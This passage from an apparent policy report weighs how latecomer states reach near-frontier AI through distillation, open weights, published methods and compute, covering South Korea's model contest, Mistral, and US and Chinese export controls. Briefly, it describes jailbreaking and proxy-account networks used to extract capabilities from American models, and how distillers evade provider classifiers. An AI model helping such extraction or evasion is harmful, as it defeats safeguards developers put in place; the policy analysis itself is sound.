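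Answers from Fable 5 could have helped with K3 only in the last weeks of post-training. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that Moonshot's chief executive had already described the work on K3's architecture and training in a March talk. Their help may still have been valuable, especially for coding.

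The timing also complicates the American account. According to SCSP's rough readings from Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about nine by November 2025. K3 later came within five points of Fable 5. Most of the narrowing therefore came well before the campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, and probably before most of those it described in February 2026. But in 2024 Microsoft's researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

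SCSP favours stronger measures against distillation but accepts that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from gains from distillation. Just Security, which calls for sanctions, also says outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

The autumn of 2026 partly tested whether Chinese companies depended on distillation, because American companies had strengthened their defences against it. Chinese companies then released no new flagship model for about two months, which sceptics took as proof of dependence. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, a Chinese commentator called it the most direct counterexample. Neither inference is very strong, because two months is a short gap between flagship models and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier.

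The blog Interconnected argues that companies distil to make up for a lack of good data. Its author visited most of China's leading laboratories and found no equivalent of the American training-data industry. The shortage would affect small independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax most, while Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses. If that is right, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, since a data industry is much easier to build than a chip industry. But Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba doesn't fit the argument well, because a company with plenty of its own data apparently wanted Claude's answers too.

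The gap in computing power can also be used to estimate how far Chinese models should trail. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power in 2025 and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3. With the catch-up rates of 3 to 20 used earlier, the formula *L* = ln *k* / ln(*rg*) gives an expected lag of five to eight months. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. On these figures, companies with good but not exceptional methods would have done about as well as China's did.

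Individual Chinese companies often had a larger compute deficit than the national ratio indicates. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined. A tenfold deficit gives a predicted lag of six to 11 months, and each company's own deficit was larger than that. Their best models may therefore owe more to efficient engineering, borrowed methods or distillation. All three probably helped, but the evidence doesn't support calling distillation the main cause.

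The shortage also seems to be getting worse. Before K3 came out, Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as Zhipu's chief executive, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. The gap on the index had widened during 2025. K3 then reversed part of that change, but Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and China can't yet produce enough good chips of its own.

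### What other latecomers would have to replace

China had 14% of the world's high-end computing power even while it was considered behind, and few other latecomer states have a comparable share. Huawei and other Chinese companies also design AI chips. These chips trail Nvidia's, but Chinese developers could run models on them if American supplies stopped, and they give China a chance to close the hardware gap later.

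Chinese laboratories had rich backers as well. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba and ByteDance could pay for AI research from their other businesses. Because several such companies were working at once, one failed training run didn't end the country's chances of staying near the frontier, and each company could learn from the others' papers.

Chinese laboratories also have a large home market with little competition from the strongest American models, since companies such as Anthropic don't sell there. Within three days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot had more customers than it could serve. A company in a small state would have to compete for customers with Claude, GPT, Gemini and now Kimi.

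Finally, China trains enough AI researchers to staff several frontier projects, even though many leave for the United States. Engineers elsewhere can copy DeepSeek's method of compressing attention as soon as they read about it, but it would take them much longer to assemble a team that could have invented it or that could run training as reliably. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for two months without having to restart from an earlier version of the model.

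## Have other latecomer states been able to use the same routes?

No other latecomer state has as much computing power or as many AI researchers as China, but several have funded their own models. South Korea provides the clearest test because its government gave several teams the same task and an outside company scored the results.

### South Korea's contest

The South Korean government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025. It wanted Korean models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Fifteen groups of companies applied, and the science ministry chose five. It planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two were left.

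*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the project's total government budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented computing power equal to about 3,000 H100 chips and spent about $45 million on data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only the start-up Upstage accepted.

In January 2026 the ministry removed the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI from the contest, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI had finished last. Naver had used encoders (small networks that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process) from Alibaba's Qwen models. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the ministry considered this a breach of the contest's "sovereignty" requirement.

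Naver had trained the language model itself and said it could replace the encoders at any time. Kan and colleagues add that the ministry settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The rule let teams copy a foreign design but required them to train all the weights themselves. This was harsh on Naver, but the rule makes the later Korean results better evidence of what a state can do without foreign weights.

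The ministry filled the gap with Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees and $17 million in funding. In August 2026 its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The best closed models scored 61 to 63. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that a Korean model would have needed more than 57 to meet the 95% target.

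Motif's 16-point lead over LG is as large as its gap to the world's best model. LG and SK Telecom are far richer than Motif and built models more than twice as large, so money and size didn't determine the ranking.

The ministry nevertheless eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40% of the result, experts' opinions for 35% and user tests for 25%. Motif came last with both the experts and the users, according to Kan and colleagues, who object that the users knew which company had made each model and that the experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". Motif also filed an objection.

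One possible explanation is that Motif had tuned its model to the index. The ministry asked the testing company about this, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Another is that the judges valued other things. The index consists mainly of English text (Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), whereas the ministry's own benchmark covered Korean, safety and reliability. Motif 3's score is therefore good evidence of its reasoning and coding ability, but weaker evidence of how useful it would be in a Korean government office.

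### Training from scratch with published methods

Motif 3 has 314 billion weights, of which 13.2 billion are active for each token, and Motif pretrained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens. This took about 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek used about three times as many for V3 and ten times as many for V4-Pro.

The company had 768 Nvidia B200 chips, which the government provided. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the pretraining run would have taken about 15 days. Kan and colleagues estimate that all the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. That is roughly the price of renting all 768 chips for five months at $5 per chip per hour, so the pretraining run may have used about a tenth of the total. Most of the rest would have gone into experiments and post-training.

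Chinese laboratories supplied many of the ideas. According to Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), the model uses DeepSeek's compressed attention and its method of linking layers, and a technique from Qwen that controls how much of each attention result passes through. The company trained it with the Muon optimiser and a stabilising method published by Moonshot. It also used DeepSeek's free software for fast 8-bit calculations.

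Motif added ideas of its own. Ordinary attention gives some weight to irrelevant words, so Motif's version calculates a second set of attention results and subtracts it from the first:

*D* = *H*_signal − λ*H*_noise

The subtraction cancels patterns the two share, which are mostly noise. The model sets λ between 0 and 1 for each token. In tests on models with about 10 billion weights, this design needed 9.2% fewer tokens than DeepSeek's attention to reach the same training loss.

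Some published methods didn't work until Motif changed them. Muon can make attention scores grow too large, and Moonshot's remedy is to shrink the two sets of weights that produce them, called queries and keys. The usual version divides the correction equally. In Motif's design, five queries share each key, and equal corrections shrank the keys almost to zero. Motif fixed this by giving the keys a smaller share of the correction:

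*r* = 1/(1 + √*G*)

*G* is the number of queries per key, so with *G* = 5 the keys receive 31% of the correction instead of half. DeepSeek's links between layers also caused trouble, because they could double a layer's output, and repeated doubling produced extreme values. Motif gradually lowered the maximum multiplier from two to one during training.

A team with no experience of large training runs might have struggled to find these faults. Published methods spared Motif years of research, but it still needed engineers who could tell why a run was going wrong.

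Motif also used distillation, with its own models as teachers. It trained six specialists with reinforcement learning and a seventh, for software engineering, on written examples. It then combined their skills in one model through on-policy distillation, much as DeepSeek did for V4. SK Telecom (2025) had a similar plan for A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights that it presented as a teacher for smaller Korean models. Both companies could do this without access to a foreign model. However, Motif's pretraining data included synthetic questions and answers. If foreign models generated some of them, Motif 3 is less independent of those models than it appears from its weights.

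### How far behind is Motif 3?

Motif puts its lag at three to five months, according to *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"* (서, 2026). There seems to be no independent estimate of the model's lag, but comparing it with DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a rough one. In July, a preview of Motif 3 scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, the same as V4 Pro, which had come out three months earlier.

At its release, V4 Pro was about two months behind closed models on DeepSeek's chosen tests and eight months behind on the US government's. Adding three months gives Motif's preview a lag of five to 11 months. The finished model scored three points higher and came out a few weeks later, so its lag was probably a little shorter.

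Motif 3 may therefore have been within six months of the frontier on public tests, but probably not on private ones. Kan and colleagues called it the best open-weight model from outside China, ahead of Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Motif achieved this as a small company. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion, more than a hundred times as much as Motif.

Upstage had a stronger model than the one it entered in the contest. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reports that this model, Solar Pro 4, scored 42 and that Artificial Analysis ranked South Korea a clear third in AI, behind the United States and China. The ranking shows little about how far South Korea is behind those two countries.

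### Adapting was cheaper

Spending $15 million on Motif 3 was hard to justify for a state that only wanted a capable model. In the same month, the free Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, five points more than Motif 3 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Its 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on a single modern chip. GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53, and Kimi K3 was stronger still.

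A state could have downloaded any of these models and spent the $15 million adapting it. Adaptation gives the most capability per dollar, almost regardless of how much the extra training helps, because the downloaded model is already better and is free.

It is also unclear whether Korea needed to pretrain its own models to get good Korean. The five highest-ranked models in Artificial Analysis' *Korean Language*, which score 92 or 93, are all closed American models from late 2025 and early 2026. A Korean model might still be better on local law or culture, which a general language test may not measure.

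Several smaller efforts have taken the cheaper route of adapting existing open-weight models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built versions of its SEA-LION model on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen to work better in South-East Asian languages. India's Sarvam AI built Sarvam-M on a French model, Mistral Small, and later announced larger models it had trained from scratch. In the United Arab Emirates, a university and the technology company G42 made K2 Think (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) by further training Qwen2.5-32B on examples of written reasoning and with reinforcement learning.

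K2 Think and most other national models built on a foreign base combined adaptation with methods used in distillation, so it is hard to say how much each approach contributed. No state's programme isolates the effect of distilling a closed frontier model, and a developer that distilled one would have legal reasons not to disclose it. The results by route are therefore much better evidence of how adaptation compares with pretraining than of how well distillation works.

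Quite small states can also pretrain models domestically. Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. The developers prioritized transparency and respect for data owners' wishes, so Apertus is a poor test of how close Switzerland could get to the frontier if it tried. The UAE's Falcon 180B, from 2023, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, also more than DeepSeek-V3.

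There is too little evidence to estimate how far these four states' newest models lag behind the frontier. An Emirati or Indian model could be closer than the 2025 models suggest.

### France's Mistral

France has followed a more commercial path. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* listed France, with South Korea and the UAE, among the notable contributors after the United States and China. France's best-known developer, Mistral, trains its own base models and had raised €1.7 billion in a single funding round by September 2025.

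Epoch AI has scored several Mistral models on its capabilities index. The lags in the first three rows of this table are measured from the first closed model with at least the same score, using central estimates. The last two rows use Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which changed its tests between August and November, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.

| Model | Training compute | Score | Best closed model | Lag |
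|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 121 | – | 11 months |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024 version) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 129 | – | five or six months |
| Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | not disclosed | 135 | – | eight months |
| Motif 3 (August 2026) | about 10^24 | 47 | 63 | roughly five to 11 months |
| Mistral Large 4 (tested November 2026) | not disclosed | 26 | about 58 | probably over seven months |

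Mistral and Motif both train their own base models. The lag for Mistral Medium 3 is especially uncertain because its score has an interval of 126 to 140. At the upper end, it would have been less than five months behind.

Mistral Large 2 shows that a French company could get to about the edge of the near-frontier range in 2024. But this model used compute less efficiently than DeepSeek-V3. It took as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and more than six times as much as V3, which came out five weeks later and scored four points higher.

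Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives Mistral Large 4 a score of 26, up from the 9 its predecessor received in Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*. Mistral Medium 3.5, which Mistral (2026) described in April as "frontier-class", scored 5.

Estimating Mistral Large 4's lag from its score of 26 requires some guesswork. The best downloadable models scored 32 in late October. If Kimi K3 was at or near that level, it was stronger than Mistral Large 4. Raschka's measure puts K3 level with GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April, so Mistral Large 4 would have been more than seven months behind in late November. K3.1 Pro scored 46, far above Mistral Large 4.

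Mistral itself seems to see the value of other developers' weights. Its own service also offers the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to Artificial Analysis.

### Amazon's Ergo

A shortage of chips could explain South Korea's and France's results, but Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, also trails Moonshot's K3.1 Pro by about three months on Raschka's measure. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, designs its own AI chips and faces no export controls.

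Plenty of computing power was therefore not enough for Amazon to match a Chinese company that struggled to get enough chips. In the Korean contest, Motif did better than much richer Korean companies, and the comparison between Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-V3 supports the same conclusion. A state that buys a large computing cluster may still not get a near-frontier model.

But the comparison can't show that compute matters little, because Amazon may not have used much of its compute on Ergo. The model has about a trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active. K3 has roughly twice as many active weights, so training Ergo on the same amount of text would take about half as much compute. Amazon also uses its chips to serve cloud customers, and an open model may not be its main concern. The American companies that put the most compute into AI keep their best models closed, and those models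 lead the world.

Ergo was also much closer to the frontier than Motif 3. It matches Claude Fable 5, which scored 62 on the Intelligence Index in August, 15 points more than Motif 3. Ergo was just inside the six-month limit when Amazon released it. Motif 3 was therefore almost certainly no longer the best open-weight model from outside China by December.

### What these states can and can't do

Any of these states can run a strong foreign model if it has the chips, and Singapore, India and the UAE have adapted one. South Korea, France, Switzerland and the UAE have also pretrained large models at home. Training a near-frontier model is harder. France's Mistral Large 2 came close to that standard in 2024 and South Korea's Motif 3 may have met it on public tests, but neither country has a late-2026 model that is clearly within six months of the frontier, and none of these states has come close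 to leading.

It is hard to judge from one good model whether South Korea can keep up, especially since Motif, the company that built it, lost its government support soon afterward. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to move abroad to find money and chips, in which case South Korea could lose the team.

The Korean government has begun to doubt its plan. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in September that the project would continue but that Korea must also pursue frontier AI. The ministry was reportedly considering a special company for this, though it said it had not decided. Kim (2026), in *Top AAII Motif Eliminated*, reports that the possible investment runs to trillions of won, or at least several hundred million dollars. The ministry argued that American and Chinese progress had made the original project insufficient. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, replied that both countries'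 models were already improving when the project began. Han has a point, because a target of 95% of the frontier rises as the frontier advances.

South Korea may soon have far more computing power. In July, companies there announced plans for data centres with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, over 4,000 times the power that Motif's cluster uses. Kan and colleagues expect developers to sell much of this capacity to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Korea still depends on Nvidia for the chips because its own AI chip companies are well behind. If a team as good as Motif's gets even a small part of the new capacity, its results will be a much better test of whether a lack of chips held Korea back.

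## Can governments and leading companies close these routes?

South Korea's developers built on methods that Chinese companies chose to publish, and states that adapt foreign models depend on weights that the models' developers chose to release. Companies can stop publishing methods and releasing weights, and governments can pressure them to stop.

### Withholding the next weights

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but Moonshot and its competitors could withhold the weights of their next models, and the existing ones would then become outdated quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model released on 1 September 2026. If nobody publishes stronger weights, the best downloadable model will be more than six months behind the frontier from 1 March 2027.

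Meta has already become less committed to open releases. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could afford to give models away because selling access to them wasn't its business. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By December 2026 the best American open-weight model came from Amazon.

In 2025 Alibaba offered its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as a service, but it kept publishing the weights of smaller ones. Small models can be strong, as Qwen 3.8 27B shows, so a state that loses access to a company's best weights can still get a useful model.

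Releasing weights also has to make business sense. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year, and that their models would show the effects three to nine months later. A developer short of money could delay releasing weights rather than stop. Moonshot, for example, published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it began selling access to the model, and could protect its sales by waiting several months instead. Lambert also expects new sources of funding for open models, because states and companies don't want to depend on a single supplier.

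The Chinese government has more influence over near-frontier open models than any other government, because the best ones are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3 is above that threshold, with 2.8 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below it, with 1.6 trillion.

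For now, the draft largely exempts open releases. It excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and Caixin reports that future open releases would get automatic licences. But the government could tighten even an automatic licensing procedure later. Companies must already register some exports, such as licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, until the final rules take effect. Open releases have continued. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 weights were available within a week of the draft. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

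The United States has dropped its export-control category for certain model weights. The Biden administration created it in a January 2025 rule, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Commerce Department formally removed the category in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

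Lambert thinks an American ban on powerful open models would fail because another state would train one and release it. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but it is weaker if both the United States and China hold back their best weights. The next candidates to release one would be companies such as Motif and Mistral, whose latest models are not clearly near the frontier.

### Making closed models harder to copy

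In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) considers a ban on distillation technically unenforceable because even legitimate customers can train another model on the answers they buy. Companies can still make distillation slower and more expensive.

One defence is to hide the model's reasoning and show only the final answer or a short summary. But then honest customers can't check the model's steps. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop somebody from collecting finished code or asking the model to grade another model's work.

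Companies can also check who their customers are. Just Security reports that Anthropic tightened verification for the types of account that fraudsters used most, and that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

Bulk use is hard to detect when the requests come from many accounts. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Providers therefore have to look for similarities between accounts, and Anthropic has trained classifiers to do this.

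Such classifiers can easily flag the wrong accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 25,000 of them belong to a distillation campaign. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 23,750 campaign accounts and 99,750 legitimate ones, so about four out of five flagged accounts would be legitimate. If the company cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, about 70% of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign, but the classifier would still flag almost 10,000 legitimate ones.

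The most effective defence is probably to delay a model's release or offer it only to vetted customers, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. This costs the company revenue, which Interconnected expects to affect independent laboratories more than those inside large technology companies.

A follower can also switch to a different teacher model. Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards against copying had slowed its work, but that the latest Google and Meta models were attractive substitutes. Coordination among American companies may help to close such gaps. They have been working together against unauthorised distillation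 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a critical commentary from Fudan University.

Closed-model companies cannot prevent distillation from open-weight models, however closely they coordinate. Even if these companies fully protected their own models, latecomers would lose only the extra benefit of distilling from a stronger closed model, which may be large in fields where open models are weak and small elsewhere.

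### The White House memorandum

The US government's first major response to distillation was NSTM-4, a memorandum that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026. In it, the office accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of using networks of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

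The memorandum promises more help for developers than punishment for offenders. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the government would help developers detect extraction, encourage them to share information, and work out with them how to hold offenders accountable. Sharing information helps because a reseller banned by one company can move its customers to another.

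A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. In July, after Kimi K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built models on "theft".

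### Methods that anyone can read about

Efficient methods are the hardest to contain because a developer can learn one from a paper or hire someone who has used it. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, small developers like Motif would probably suffer more than the American leaders, who can afford to run the experiments themselves.

Secrecy helps the leaders only for a time, as DeepSeek's quick answer to o1 showed. Companies can protect the details longer, especially the data and the small engineering fixes that never appear in papers, but employees who change jobs take some of this knowledge with them.

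Export controls can't easily control this kind of knowledge. The Chinese draft covers technology sales, technology licences and changes in a company's ownership, all of which leave records, but it exempts published papers. A government that wants to stop a rival from using an efficient method has a better chance of restricting the chips the method runs on.

### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

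A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The department's export-control bureau says the rule should stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Under the rule, anyone who sends advanced American chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same requirement applies to anyone who transfers chips already at the data centre or changes their use.

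The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its processing performance is about 15,800, and it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at 750 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s.

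If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 330 B200s could complete a pretraining run the size of Motif 3's in about 35 days. A run of 2.8 × 10^25 operations, the estimate used earlier for Kimi K3, would take them 2.7 years.

A Chinese company might try to rent smaller clusters in many places. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that work together as one system, but separate sites could each stay below the threshold. These sites would be little use for pretraining, but they could serve users or perhaps generate some of the attempts used in reinforcement learning.

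Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Some companies reacted before the deadline. Moonshot abandoned its deal in Indonesia, and The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. These latecomer states are not its main target, but the US government fears that companies there will divert the chips. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement. Singapore's government could therefore need a licence for a national computing cluster when an American cloud company operating there does not, which would give Singapore more computing power nearby but less control over it.

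### The delays of autumn 2026

American companies strengthened their defences against distillation before the chip rule took effect, so autumn 2026 offers a rough test of the two measures. On 26 November, Reuters reported that Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5 and that Moonshot might take much longer to produce its next major model. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro only a month earlier.

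The delay to GLM-5.5 is the best evidence that safeguards against distillation work, but it is weak evidence. Two people told Reuters that the model was late, and one of them said the safeguards were partly to blame. The chip rule can't explain much of the delay so far, because it took effect more than halfway through the month and gave existing data centres another 90 days. But one of Reuters' sources said the rule could push the release from the end of the year into early 2027 or later.

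Z.AI also had other reasons to be late. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4's base model, and large training runs often go wrong. The company had also begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips. Moving training to unfamiliar hardware can take months, though nobody has said whether GLM-5.5 was trained there. If pretraining was late, the safeguards are a less likely explanation, because a closed model's answers are most useful in post-training.

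Reuters had only Moonshot's own forecast that losing all its overseas computing power would lengthen the interval between major models from six months to 12 or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to K3, which makes the forecast plausible. But the rule leaves room for smaller rentals and licences, and Constantin says Moonshot has been trying harder to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. A company that wants the rule relaxed also has a reason to overstate its effects, or to tell investors that a delay is not its own fault.

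Longer intervals between models would increase a state's average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a state switches models only when Moonshot publishes a major one, and each is 64 days behind the frontier on release, as K3.1 Pro was. With six months between models, the state's average lag would be 64 + 91 = 155 days, or about five months. With a year between them, it would be eight months, which is outside the near-frontier range. Upgrades such as K3.1 Pro, which need no new pretraining, would reduce the average lag.

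K3.1 Pro is evidence against the claim that distillation is indispensable. It was released after the stronger safeguards were in place, and all of its improvement over K3 came from post-training, where a loss of fresh answers from Claude and GPT should have had a visible effect.

However, Moonshot may have saved older answers or already switched to other teacher models. The model might also have been better, or come out earlier, without the safeguards. Nobody can observe what Moonshot would have released without them, so its progress doesn't show whether they worked. K3.1 Pro came out four weeks before the chip rule, so its success isn't evidence about that rule either.

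Comparing companies in 2027 should be more informative. Moonshot is exposed to both the safeguards and the chip rule. The rule should affect Z.AI less because it has its own data centre. It may matter more for Alibaba, which has plenty of data from its other businesses but reportedly used Nvidia chips in Malaysia. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down while Z.AI recovers, a shortage of chips would be the more likely cause. If Moonshot and Z.AI slow down and Alibaba doesn't, the safeguards would look more important. However, the safeguards could also affect Alibaba, since Anthropic has accused it of distillation too.

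### How far should the rules go?

Just Security favours escalating sanctions. The US government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and normally refuse licences for exports to them. It would then stop American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power to train AI, and penalise the people and resellers behind the fake accounts. If the companies still didn't stop, it would block their assets and their dealings with Americans. Taking these steps one at a time would give the companies a reason to change their behaviour.

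The essay acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. Blacklists also have gaps. Some Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Z.AI has released several strong models since it was added to the Entity List in January 2025.

Fedasiuk also wants sanctions, but only for industrial-scale fraud. He points out that every AI laboratory uses distillation, and argues that forcing American companies to make their models impossible to distil would protect two or three of them and harm everyone else. He expects action against the fraud to slow Chinese progress without stopping it.

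Lambert doubts that rules on distillation will determine the gap between open and closed models. He gives more weight to funding and to the data that closed-model companies get from people using their products for real work. He also worries that each alarming new closed model will increase support for burdensome rules on open ones. Broad rules could damage research in his own field, where Olmo 3 was trained partly on Qwen's answers and many academic experiments use one model's outputs to train another.

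The blog Interconnected suggests that letting some distillation continue could keep a competitor behind the company whose model it distills. This is a weak reason for leniency, because Chinese companies also use reinforcement learning, and the blog itself predicts that resourceful companies that distill will end up ahead.

Fedasiuk and Lambert may disagree less about the principle than about whether Congress would stick to it. Sanctions for running thousands of fake accounts would not affect Olmo or Thinking Machines' Inkling, but a general ban on training with another model's outputs would threaten both. Even with such a ban, an American agency would have no practical way to detect a foreign laboratory running K3.1 Pro on its own servers to train another model.

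## Do these routes make low estimates of a state's odds unreliable?

Governments can slow distillation and restrict chips, but they can't take back downloaded weights or published methods. An estimate of a state's chances based only on its chips and money may therefore be too low. The size of the error depends on what the state is trying to achieve.

### What chips and money leave out

Private investment in AI is 23 times as high in the United States as in China ($285.9 billion against $12.4 billion). Yet Stanford's AI Index found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). If China also had a 23-fold deficit in computing power, the lag formula used earlier would put it nine to 15 months behind, compared with a measured average of seven months.

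Private investment is a poor measure here, partly because it leaves out government funding and much of what large companies spend from their own revenue. Computing power is a better one, since the 5.3-fold gap between the two countries predicts a lag of five to eight months. A forecast based on a careful count of chips would have been about right for China as a whole, but too pessimistic about companies such as Moonshot.

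Uncertainty about the catch-up rate is a bigger obstacle to estimating a probability. Epoch AI's best guess is ten, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. By the same formula, a state with a tenth of the leaders' compute stays within six months of them only if the rate is at least 25. If Epoch AI's range describes a lognormal distribution, the chance of that is about 23%. A state with a fifth of the leaders' compute, roughly China's position, needs a rate of just over six, and its chance is 65%. A state with a hundredth would need a rate of 2,500, far outside the range.

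Uncertainty about the catch-up rate therefore makes low estimates unreliable mainly for states with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute or more. For them, a small change in the assumptions can push their lag above or below six months. These percentages also assume that a state's engineers can use the best methods immediately, so they are probably too high for most states.

### How past estimates of China's lag turned out

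Epoch AI measures China's lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date when the leading American model scored no more than one point higher. This gives the age of the American capability that China has matched. Another measure is how long a Chinese developer took to match the model that was leading on a given day. The two measures can differ a lot, and people who say China is "a year behind" rarely explain which they mean.

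In June 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China was years, not months, behind in language models. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. In April 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put it at two years (Le, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). A month later, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said two or three years (Analytics India Magazine, *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*). In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future estimated three to six months in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*.

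The last two columns of the table come from Epoch AI's scores, and the waits begin when the American model came out.

| Estimate | Stated lag | Measured lag on that date | Wait for a Chinese model to match the American leader |
|---|---|---|---|
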